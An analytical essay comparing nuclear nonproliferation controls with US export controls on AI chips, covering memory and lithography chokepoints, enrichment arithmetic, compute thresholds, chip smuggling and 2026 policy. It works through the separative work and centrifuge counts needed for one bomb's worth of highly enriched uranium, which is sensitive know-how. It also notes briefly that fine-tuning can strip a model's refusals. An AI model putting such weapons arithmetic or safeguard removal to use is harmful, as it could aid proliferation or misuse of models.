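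High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging limited AI chip production in 2025 more than processor dies did. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 per cent of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity that year, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor dies. Most of the other dies go into phones and computers. An AI company could therefore outbid phone makers for more dies, but for HBM and CoWoS it had few buyers to outbid except other AI companies.

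Packaging was the first step to become the tightest limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates that shortage to late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC responded by expanding its CoWoS capacity, which rose from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to around 70,000 two years later, and the shortage eased. A step dominated by one company can therefore still expand quite fast.

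Memory has been slower to recover. In the third quarter of 2026, global DRAM revenue was 369 per cent higher than a year earlier, but the amount of memory shipped rose only about 4 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research figures in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). The average price of a bit must therefore have been about four and a half times its level a year earlier. Manufacturers have a strong reason to make more, but most of the major new fabs will not open until 2028. The shortage has also reached flash memory, which stores data when the power is off. Choi (2026) reports in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* that flash revenue rose about 400 per cent in a year, while shipments rose only 14 per cent.

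The shortage also affects DDR, the standard memory for servers and PCs. DDR revenue grew by 500 per cent over the year, while HBM revenue nearly doubled. AI data centres need large amounts of both, and both are made on the same DRAM production lines. According to market researchers cited in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026), SK hynix switched part of its capacity to ordinary memory when technical problems delayed its newest HBM. The underlying limit is therefore DRAM production capacity, and HBM requires further skills that only three companies have mastered on a large scale.

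HBM is also the largest cost in an accelerator. Memory's share of component costs rose from 52 to 63 per cent between early 2024 and late 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines, including the EUV machines, which pushes the shortage up the supply chain to ASML. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, writes that the company had planned to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and possibly by the same again in 2028, but that customers want more. Even after a lithography machine arrives, chips from the new production line take more than a year to reach the shops, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

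A chokepoint depends on having few suppliers, whether or not their product is scarce. HBM currently has few suppliers and is also scarce, which makes export controls easier to impose. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new US rules closed that market. Within a year, American designers were buying nearly everything the three HBM makers could produce, so the companies had no trouble replacing the lost sales. They might resist such controls much harder if the market were oversupplied.

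### The two bottlenecks compared

The chip supply chain has fewer suppliers at its narrowest points than the nuclear industry. By Acton's count, fourteen states ran enrichment plants in 2016. Only one company sells EUV lithography machines, and three make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The closest nuclear parallel is the United States, which until the early 1970s enriched nearly all the uranium for power reactors outside the communist countries. European governments then built their own plants, partly to avoid depending on the United States.

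Ownership also affects how a government applies the controls. Governments own much of the enrichment industry. Rosatom in Russia and CNNC in China are state companies, the French state controls Orano, and the British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco. These governments can often stop a sale by telling their own companies not to make it. ASML, TSMC and the memory makers answer mainly to private shareholders, so governments have to write rules and enforce them against companies that want to sell whatever the rules still allow. These companies also have influence of their own. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that TSMC has become more open about the bargaining power that its lead gives it.

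Entering the chip industry costs far more than enriching uranium. Acton's minimum for enrichment was a few hundred million dollars, while a single leading-edge fab costs around $20 billion, assuming its owner can buy the machines. A weapons programme can succeed with an inefficient plant that makes enough material for one or two bombs a year, but a country that wants to compete in AI needs hundreds of thousands of chips and has to keep improving them because its rivals do.

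The greatest practical difference may be that a fab depends on foreign suppliers for as long as it runs. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* puts service and upgrades at €8.2 billion, a quarter of all sales. Part of that pays for upgrades that make machines faster, so the figure overstates what a fab must spend to keep running. Still, ASML's engineers diagnose faults and carry out preventive maintenance at customers' sites. In EUV machines, tin from the light source gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, and the operator has to clean or replace it. Fabs also need a steady supply of very pure chemicals and gases, and some light-sensitive coatings keep for only a few months.

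An enrichment plant, by contrast, depends little on foreign suppliers once a country has built it with its own centrifuges, though it still needs power, uranium and some spare parts. The best centrifuges run for decades inside sealed casings with almost no maintenance. Poor ones break often, as Iran's early models did, but a country that has learned to make centrifuges can also make the replacements. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have created, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them without help from a foreign manufacturer.

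Suppliers could withdraw support from a fab years after selling it the machines, something nuclear suppliers can rarely do to a centrifuge plant. The October 2022 rules already restrict such support by requiring Americans to get a licence before they support the production of advanced chips in China. No government has yet tested a complete cut-off on a large advanced fab, so it is less certain how quickly one would work. A fab that expects a cut-off can stockpile parts, strip some machines to keep others running and hire engineers who have worked for the manufacturer. Output would probably decline over months or years, with the most complex machines failing first.

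Finally, nuclear exporters readily sell low-enriched uranium but tightly restrict the centrifuges that enrich it, because a buyer with only reactor fuel is still far from a bomb. By contrast, a finished AI chip already provides the capability that the controls are meant to limit, so the United States restricts chips and HBM as well as chipmaking machines. The machines are much easier to track than the chips. ASML sells about 50 EUV systems a year, each the size of a bus, and its own staff install and service them. An AI chip fits in a suitcase, and chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by the end of 2025.

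### Does AI have an input that suppliers can withhold?

Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that AI has no input that suppliers can withhold, though they acknowledge that the industry is concentrated, naming TSMC, ASML and Nvidia. They consider this lead temporary, and also partial because slightly less advanced skills are spreading fast. They add that states have less reason to collect large numbers of controlled chips if open models a little behind the best are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes.

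The claim that there is no such input is too strong as a description of the present. Only ASML sells EUV machines, and only a few companies can make HBM in quantity. Sastry and colleagues call the supply chain "highly inelastic", meaning that output responds slowly when demand rises, and the memory shortage supports this. Some of the richest companies have been unable to buy all the memory they want, even at several times the old price, and a country that the suppliers refuse to serve is in a worse position.

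However, suppliers can only stop a country from getting the newest chips in large numbers and at a reasonable cost, not from getting computing power altogether. A country without EUV machines can still make accelerators with repeated DUV exposures, as Huawei's share of the market shows, whereas a country with neither enriched uranium nor plutonium cannot make a bomb. Horowitz and Kahn's argument is stronger on this point. The chokepoint protects against training and running the most capable models on a large scale, where the number and quality of chips matter most, but not against uses for which somewhat older chips are enough.

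The two kinds of scarcity also have different causes. A bomb physically requires fissile material, and investment cannot change that. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines because it has decades of accumulated skill, suppliers that have learned alongside it and customers who paid for the work. Another country can try to build all of that, and no law of physics requires advanced chips to be made with EUV. Uranium enrichment also depends on skill, and it spread, but bombs still need fissile material, whereas better algorithms might reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability.

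Even so, the scarcity may not end soon. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said in October 2026 that Chinese makers of lithography machines had not made significant progress, according to 财新网's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026) reports that some of ASML's customers are already trying to place orders for 2029 and 2030, which suggests that they do not expect another supplier by then.

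## How much is enough: a bomb's worth of material and a useful cluster of chips

No supply control stops everything, so the people who enforce one need to know how much can get through before it has failed. Nuclear material has an official figure in kilograms, but chips have only legal thresholds, and exceeding one does not produce anything as definite as a bomb.

### A bomb's worth of material

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For uranium below 20 per cent enrichment, which a state would have to enrich further, it is 75 kilograms of contained uranium-235. These figures allow for losses during processing and are not critical masses, the smallest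 amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

The agency plans its inspections around this unit. Inspectors must be able to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity from a plant, and they must visit often enough to notice a sudden diversion in time. The right interval between visits depends on how fast a well-prepared state could turn the material into bomb components. The glossary puts this conversion time at 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form, 1 to 3 months for material still inside spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

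The main criticism is that the figures are too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and later designs needed less. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often. Because the agency is, in Moore's view, chronically underfunded, any change to the values becomes a political fight among its members. The significant quantity therefore depends partly on the agency's budget, and a state might be able to divert enough material for a weapon while staying below it.

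### The work of enriching it

A state without highly enriched uranium has to make it. Calculating the effort in separative work units (SWU) starts from a value function, which assigns a number to each kilogram of uranium according to x, the share of uranium-235 in it:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The value is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as either one becomes purer. The separative work is the total value of everything that leaves the plant minus the value of what went in:

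SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

P, T and F are the masses, in kilograms, of the product, the depleted waste (called tails) and the feed, and p, t and f are their enrichments.

Suppose a state wants one significant quantity as uranium enriched to 90 per cent. It starts from natural uranium, at 0.711 per cent, and leaves 0.3 per cent in the tails. The product weighs 27.8 kilograms, since 25 of them must be uranium-235. The feed follows from the fact that no uranium-235 disappears:

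F = P × (p − t) / (f − t) = about 6,062 kg

That leaves 6,035 kilograms of tails, and the work comes to:

27.8 × 1.758 + 6,035 × 5.771 − 6,062 × 4.869 = about 5,360 SWU

Most of this work comes early. By the time the plant reaches 4.5 per cent enrichment, a normal grade for reactor fuel, it has reduced 6,062 kilograms of uranium to 593 and done about 3,700 SWU, or 69 per cent of the total. Matthew Bunn, who studies nuclear security at Harvard, also puts the proportion at about two-thirds in his lecture slides. By 20 per cent enrichment, the plant has done about nine-tenths of the work. Enrichment mostly means removing uranium-238. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of it for every atom of uranium-235, and reactor fuel only about 21, so the later stages handle much less material.

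The number of centrifuges this takes depends heavily on their design. Iran's first model, the IR-1, produces somewhat less than 1 SWU a year, and the table uses 0.8. Modern European machines produce far more, and 40 SWU a year is a cautious estimate for them.

| Starting material | SWU still needed | IR-1 machines running for a year | Modern machines running for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,062 kg of natural uranium | 5,360 | 6,700 | 134 |
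| 593 kg at 4.5% | 1,660 | 2,080 | 42 |
| 1,667 kg at 4.5%, using only part of its uranium-235 | 740 | 920 | 18 |

The last row starts with 75 kilograms of uranium-235, the IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium. A state with that much can leave two-thirds of the uranium-235 in the tails and still have enough for a bomb, which saves more than half the remaining enrichment work. Real plants lose some output to breakdowns and imperfect cascades, so these are minimum figures. They still explain why the 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's centrifuges and also made it give up 98 per cent of its low-enriched uranium, as Bunn notes.

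A commercial plant could produce a bomb's worth of material much faster. In *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Goldston, Walker and Glaser consider a plant with a capacity of 4 million SWU a year. If its operator suitably reconnected a single unit, one-eighth of the plant, that unit could produce 17 significant quantities a month. Each would take about 2,450 SWU, less than half the figure for natural uranium, which suggests that the plant would start from partly enriched material.

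### From processing power to numbers of chips

US export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of each operation. An Nvidia H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. It runs half as fast at 16 bits, so its TPP stays the same. Multiplying by bit length lets regulators compare chips designed for different bit lengths. Researchers often use a simpler unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which counts each chip by its speed relative to an H100's.

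The November 2026 rule requires a licence when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster. The January 2025 framework, now rescinded, had an exception for small orders. As *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains* summarises it, a buyer outside those countries could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year. Nvidia's published speeds give these approximate numbers of chips:

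| Chip | TPP per chip | H100e | Chips in 12,000,000 TPP | Chips in 26,900,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 1 | 760 | 1,700 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 | 330 | 750 |
| B200 in a GB200 system | 40,000 | 2.5 | 300 | 670 |

The GB200 system combines B200s with Nvidia's general-purpose processors, and Epoch AI rates each of its AI chips as about 10 per cent more powerful than a standalone B200. The system usually comes as a rack of 72 AI chips, so four racks fall just under the November threshold and five exceed it.

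The November limit applies to all the computing power a customer can use at one time, while the January 2025 limit applied to a year's deliveries. A buyer who used the full January allowance for three years could have built up the equivalent of 5,100 H100s.

Both are tiny beside the leading clusters. Epoch AI ranks SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest AI data centre in the world, and Elon Musk announced it as a gigawatt-scale project. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a gigawatt can power half a million chips in GB200 systems, or about 1.25 million H100e. The November threshold is less than a thousandth of that. It is also small compared with the supply of new chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped Google TPUs totalling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026.

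Time also matters, because TPP measures speed rather than total work. Its closest nuclear counterpart is a plant's capacity in SWU per year, while the SWU itself corresponds to the total number of operations in a training run. The January 2025 framework used total operations as well as TPP, setting its threshold for controlled model weights at 10²⁶ operations. Leading developers have since passed that threshold. If the chips run at 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, a typical rate for large training runs, 760 H100s need more than ten years to reach it and the gigawatt cluster needs between two and three days.

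Chips have no counterpart to the significant quantity. Physics sets the amount of material a bomb needs, though the amount also depends on the designer's skill. The IAEA's uranium figures have stayed the same since 1980. Any threshold for computing power is partly arbitrary, and its meaning changes over time. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, so a fixed 12,000,000 TPP is a shrinking share of the world's supply.

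TPP also does not measure memory. An H100 and an H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the H100. That difference matters most when running a finished model, because the chip then often waits for data. Epoch AI has built an index for running models that also includes memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A limit written in TPP therefore restricts training more accurately than it restricts use.

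### Size, power and cost

Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), describes how much smaller enrichment plants have become. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. Such a plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and by 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

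Commercial centrifuges usually use 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so 5,360 SWU spread over a year would take an average of about 31 kilowatts. Crude machines use more power, and thousands of IR-1s would need a bigger hall, but the plant would still be far smaller than Oak Ridge. Acton's much higher minimum cost, a few hundred million dollars, is for enrichment on what he calls a meaningful scale, not for one bomb a year.

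The chip costs in the comparison below use Epoch AI's average of $25,000 for an H100 and the $44,000 to $49,000 per chip that it cites for complete GB200 racks. The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per H100 and 2 kilowatts per GB200 chip, including cooling.

| | Power | Space | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge plant, one bomb a year | About 30 kW | School cafeteria | About $20 million |
| 300 GB200 chips, the November 2026 threshold | About 600 kW | One room | $13–15 million |
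| 100,000 H100s | About 140 MW | Large factory | $2.5 billion for the chips alone |
| 500,000 GB200 chips | About 1,000 MW | Several very large buildings | $22–25 billion |

A cluster at the November threshold costs slightly less than Kemp's plant and uses about twenty times as much power. It would still be hard to find, because hospitals and office blocks use as much electricity. The machines also look the same from the outside whether they hold a company database or an AI model.

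Like Oak Ridge, a frontier cluster is harder to hide than a centrifuge plant. xAI put its first Colossus cluster of 100,000 H100s in a former appliance factory in Memphis in 2024. A site of that size needs its own substation or generators and rows of cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Outsiders can therefore follow the biggest projects even in countries that publish little. Epoch AI estimates, for instance, that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

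A satellite image can reveal a data centre, but not whether its racks contain smuggled Nvidia chips or legal Huawei ones. An owner can also divide a cluster among many smaller buildings, although the slower links between them make it harder to train on all the chips at once. A government that supports the project has no reason to hide it. Visibility helps most in third countries, where the authorities can send someone to look inside.

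### How much leakage each control can bear

A nuclear control has failed once a determined state gets one bomb's worth of material. The panel estimates that the world has 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, and a bomb's worth is about one part in 45,000 of that. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chief executive has said the company sold 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025. The same fraction of those chips would be about 155, enough for about twenty servers.

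An interception rate that amounts to failure for nuclear material can be a large, if incomplete, success for chips. Suppose, for illustration, that a control stops 95 per cent of attempts. A smuggler who tries 20 times to move a bomb's worth of uranium has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, which may be enough. A buyer who orders 100,000 accelerators in small lots can expect to receive about 5,000. The buyer can still train a model with those, but a training run planned for all 100,000 would take at least 20 times as long.

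The timing of detection is also less critical for chips. The IAEA estimates that missing plutonium metal could be made into bomb components in 7 to 10 days. Smuggled chips have to be installed in servers and run for weeks or months to train a large model, and their owner will want to reuse them for the next one. An enforcement agency that finds them late can still prevent some of their use by stopping repairs or further deliveries to the site.

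A control that leaks some chips is still worth having, provided it keeps the total low. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), argued that the most advanced models need large clusters, that leading developers increase their scale several-fold each year, and that export controls can therefore work by keeping large clusters out of risky places. By that reasoning, the bureau could allow small orders without giving up its aim.

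Small leaks are tolerable only up to a point, because they add up and chips from many smugglers can end up in one building. The research firm SemiAnalysis, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If so, the leaked chips together draw more power than a gigawatt cluster, though nobody has put them in one place. Enforcers would therefore do better to track the total than to count seizures, but the total is hard to track because it consists of shipments they missed.

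A few thousand chips can also be enough to train a strong model, despite being a small share of world supply. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about two months on 2,048 H800s. The H800 was Nvidia's version of the H100 for China, with slower links between chips but the same TPP. The cluster had 32 million TPP, less than three times the November threshold, and the model was close to the best of its time. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments, so developing V3 from scratch would have taken more computing power than 2,048 chips provide in two months. But V3 shows that a control has to keep the number of chips quite low to hold back a skilled developer.

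### Uses that need only a few chips

The argument for tolerating leaks depends on the user needing a large cluster, but many uses that worry governments do not require one. The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), refers to "training or running" advanced models and lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers. For all of these, someone else may already have trained the model, so the user would only have to run it.

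Memory is usually the first constraint on running a model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes, so it can hold the model with a little room to spare. Its chips cost a few hundred thousand dollars. A cluster of 760 H200s, at the November threshold, would contain 95 such servers. If each handled 50 tasks at a time, the owner could run about 4,750 AI agents at once, which is plenty for a hacking group or an influence campaign.

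Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new purpose with further training, also takes little computing power. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, counting only the parameters the model uses for that token, which in many large models are a small part of the total. For a model that uses 30 billion, fine-tuning on 100 million tokens takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. Eight H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed could do that in under two hours. In practice, the model's size may require a few more servers or a method that changes only some of the parameters, but not a frontier cluster. With the right data, fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals to help with an attack.

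For these purposes, one small leak is enough to defeat a chip control, as it is with a nuclear control, but chip enforcers lack the advantages that nuclear enforcers have. They would have to account for every group of eight chips among millions, and civilian users of the same chips would look no different from the users they were trying to stop. Open models make this even harder, as Horowitz and Kahn's argument implies, because ordinary companies and universities around the world already have the chips needed to run them.

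Computing power still matters for running models. It takes a huge number of chips to serve hundreds of millions of people, to give every officer in a large army an assistant that works all day, or to run thousands of automated researchers at full speed. A country short of chips has to choose between these uses and training its next model. A control can therefore limit how widely a large state uses AI even when it cannot stop any particular use. But a limit of 12,000,000 TPP offers hardly any protection against a small group with one target, because such a group can do its work with one-hundredth of that.

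## Preventing possession or preserving a lead

How much leakage a government can tolerate depends on what it wants its export controls to achieve. Nuclear supply controls are mostly meant to keep a state from ever having a bomb. American chip controls can at most keep China behind the United States, because China already trains strong models and makes some of its own accelerators.

### What each goal demands

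When the goal is to prevent possession, controls either succeed or fail in each country. They failed in North Korea when it tested a bomb in 2006, regardless of how many shipments customs officers had stopped before then. More American warheads would not have changed that result. Because a country needs only enough material for one bomb, suppliers have to refuse almost any sale that approaches that amount. They also cannot set a date for relaxing controls, because the goal is lost even if a country gets its first bomb after thirty years of delay. The NPT has had no end date since its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

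A lead depends on both sides' progress, so the leader can widen it by slowing the rival or by improving faster. The leader can even sell the rival some equipment as long as its own stock grows more. Controls meant to preserve a lead can also end, for instance once the rival makes equally good equipment at home, or once the lost sales cost more than the extra months of lead are worth. But no event marks their failure as clearly as a nuclear test marks the failure of nuclear controls, and an official who has never said how large the lead should be can call almost any gap a success. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds this ambiguity in American policy, which does not make clear whether Washington wants to cap China's capability, slow its growth or merely shape the conditions under which it develops.

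Nuclear policy has sometimes settled for a margin too. The 2015 deal left Iran with enrichment plants and aimed to keep it about a year away from having enough uranium for one bomb. Its main limits on enrichment were due to expire after 10 to 15 years. But enough uranium for a bomb is a fixed threshold, and the margin only had to give other governments time to react before Iran reached it. Chip policy has no such threshold unless some future AI system turns out to be one, and much of the American debate is about whether that will happen.

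### From a fixed gap to the largest possible lead

Before 2022 the United States was content with a moderate lead. According to CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), it blocked sales to China of chips that were likely to have a military use or whose sale would weaken an American advantage in commercial technology with military applications. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, called this a "sliding scale" that kept the United States a couple of generations ahead. American companies could sell China older chips as they brought out better ones.

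Sullivan abandoned that approach in a speech in September 2022, three weeks before the first chip controls. ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained* quotes him as saying that for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of ...". That goal has no natural stopping point, because any chip that helps China at all reduces the lead.

The regulations still needed thresholds, and Nvidia designed chips to fit under them. Its H20 had about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed but plenty of memory bandwidth, which made it good at running trained models. The Trump administration banned the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the ban a few months later. In December it said it would also allow sales of the H200. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, sees this as a break with the old principle that national security controls are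 not negotiable. The administration was using the controls as a tool of trade policy, and it attached a 25 per cent tariff to the chips bound for China.

One reported reason for the December decision was that the lead had already shrunk. According to press accounts quoted in a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), White House officials had concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as a comparable Nvidia system, and they expected Huawei to make a few million chips in 2026. The committee objected that Huawei was reaching that performance by linking ever larger numbers of weaker chips. The objection is fair if China is short of chips, since a system that needs more of them for the same work makes the shortage worse.

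The January 2026 rule turned the decision into regulation, and its stated aim is much more modest than Sullivan's. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that its conditions should ensure that the destination country's advanced computing does not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States. By that standard, a narrow lead is enough. The main conditions are:

- Performance: the chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, do not.
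- Volume: China's share may not exceed half the TPP of the same product shipped to American customers since it went on sale.
- American supply: the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- Use: the exporter must confirm that the buyer is not military, describe how the buyer will screen its own customers, and list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
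- Testing: an independent laboratory in the United States must check samples from every shipment.

A cap set as a ratio of American purchases suits the goal of preserving a lead, because China's allowance grows only when those purchases do. But the cap applies to each product separately, so a limit of half still allows large sales of a very popular chip. Chris McGuire helped run technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, he estimated that the cap would allow about a million H200s, which would increase the computing power China installed in 2026 by 250 per cent compared with relying on Chinese chips alone. Applying the same formula to Blackwell a year later could permit 2.5 million of Nvidia's GB300s and an increase of more than 1,000 per cent. McGuire also wrote that the H200 decision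 effectively ended the policy of keeping the largest possible lead. In practice, the decision revived something like the sliding scale, with China one generation behind.

Very few of these chips reached China. A Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none by late February (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026), and by July there had been "very few" shipments (The Standard, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). But by 11 May the bureau had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips, out of more than 3.4 million that the two companies had asked to sell, according to a House committee report described in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). In November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping the H200 to China despite its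 approvals, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress is about to take part of the policy out of the administration's control. The ban on selling Blackwell chips to China rests on regulations that the Commerce Department could rewrite, as it did for the H200. The AI Overwatch Act would make the ban law for at least 18 months.

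The bill has become milder on its way through Congress. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January, by 42 votes to 2, would have banned Blackwell sales for at least two years, according to *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (Bloomberg, 2026). It would also have cancelled existing licences for chips such as the H200, according to Khawam, and barred any new chip designed to fall just under the top threshold. In July the bill's Senate sponsor, Jim Banks, presented the 18-month version as support for President Trump's policy. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) adds that before licensing less advanced AI chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that the sale would not reduce American supply or give unauthorised users remote access.

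*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the text now attached to the annual defence bill would give Congress 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips. This power comes from the law on arms sales. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions to stop an arms sale, none of which succeeded, because Congress normally needs enough votes to override a veto. The 30-day review would mostly force an administration to defend its licences in public.

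Senate Banking chair Tim Scott endorsed the bill and two related measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the defence bill two days later, but McGuire expected all three measures to pass by the end of the year (*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2026).

An 18-month ban would make little sense for fissile material, but it is more reasonable for a chip, because by mid-2028 Blackwell will be an old design and Congress can decide again which chips count as frontier.

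### What Beijing lets its companies buy

China has limited its own purchases as well. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 again in 2025, Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy it, citing security concerns. After the H200 decision, Khawam writes, Beijing held emergency meetings and told the big technology companies to pause their orders. It later gave some of them conditional approval. Tang and Tran cite reports that companies that want foreign chips may have to buy a minimum of Chinese ones, under a "70:30" ratio, and that officials have warned firms to import only what they strictly need.

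A government seeking a bomb would have little reason to refuse weapons-grade uranium, because it needs a fixed amount and could stop depending on the supplier once it had enough. A government in a long AI race also has to consider future purchases. Every order for Nvidia chips is one Huawei does not get, and it deepens China's dependence on a supplier that Washington has already cut off more than once. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association told state media that the purpose of importing was to catch up better. McGuire suspected that the refusals were a negotiating tactic, given how short of chips Chinese companies are. Both explanations may be right, and neither suggests that China would accept permanent reliance on American hardware.

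### How far behind is China?

No government publishes a reliable count of China's AI chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total by adding up the computing power Chinese companies get through every route.

| Route | Estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
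| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The estimate for legal purchases is the most certain, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. ChinaTalk estimated smuggling and rental by simulating thousands of combinations of plausible inputs. The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high ones. The four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so if the range for each route is sound, the true range for the total should be narrower.

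The total came to about a seventh of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI had counted worldwide. Over a third of it is in other countries, where a government could cut off access. Counting in H100e understates China's capacity to run models. Its roughly 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100e, although an H20 may be better than an H100 at running models.

A companion article on ChinaTalk estimates China's needs from the work its chips have to do. It estimates that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and similar uses keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running all the time, which requires 431,000 if chips in service are busy 55 per cent of the time. Training adds 128,000, a figure extrapolated from DeepSeek's published training run to the other Chinese developers. The resulting 558,000 is the minimum China would need. The article then assumes that only 20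 per cent of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, and divides the minimum by that share to reach 2.8 million.

The agreement between the two articles is limited support for the estimate. Using 10 per cent in the last step gives 5.6 million chips, and using 30 per cent gives 1.9 million. The method also seems to count idle chips twice, since the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for work. Dividing only the running chips, including the whole training cluster, by 20 per cent gives about 1.8 million. ChinaTalk claims only that its estimate is within an order of magnitude.

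New supply matters as much as the existing stock. An early forecast for 2026 put China's chip acquisitions that year at about 320,000 B300-equivalents (the B300 is a later Blackwell chip), or very roughly 750,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 150,000 to 600,000 B300-equivalents. About 60 per cent would be legally imported H200s and 25 per cent Huawei chips. The rest would be smuggled chips or chips made abroad for Huawei through front companies. The forecast excluded rented chips. Hardly any H200s arrived, so the other sources would have supplied only about 130,000 B300-equivalents unless they grew to fill the gap.

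The lead in models is even harder to measure. In the podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* (Mallaby and McGuire, 2026), the economic writer Sebastian Mallaby put Chinese models three to six months behind, though this was not a measurement, and McGuire said he was not exactly sure. In January, Alibaba's leading AI scientist gave at most a 20 per cent chance that the world's top AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because of the shortage of computing power, according to testimony that Khawam cites.

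### Is the lead worth what it costs?

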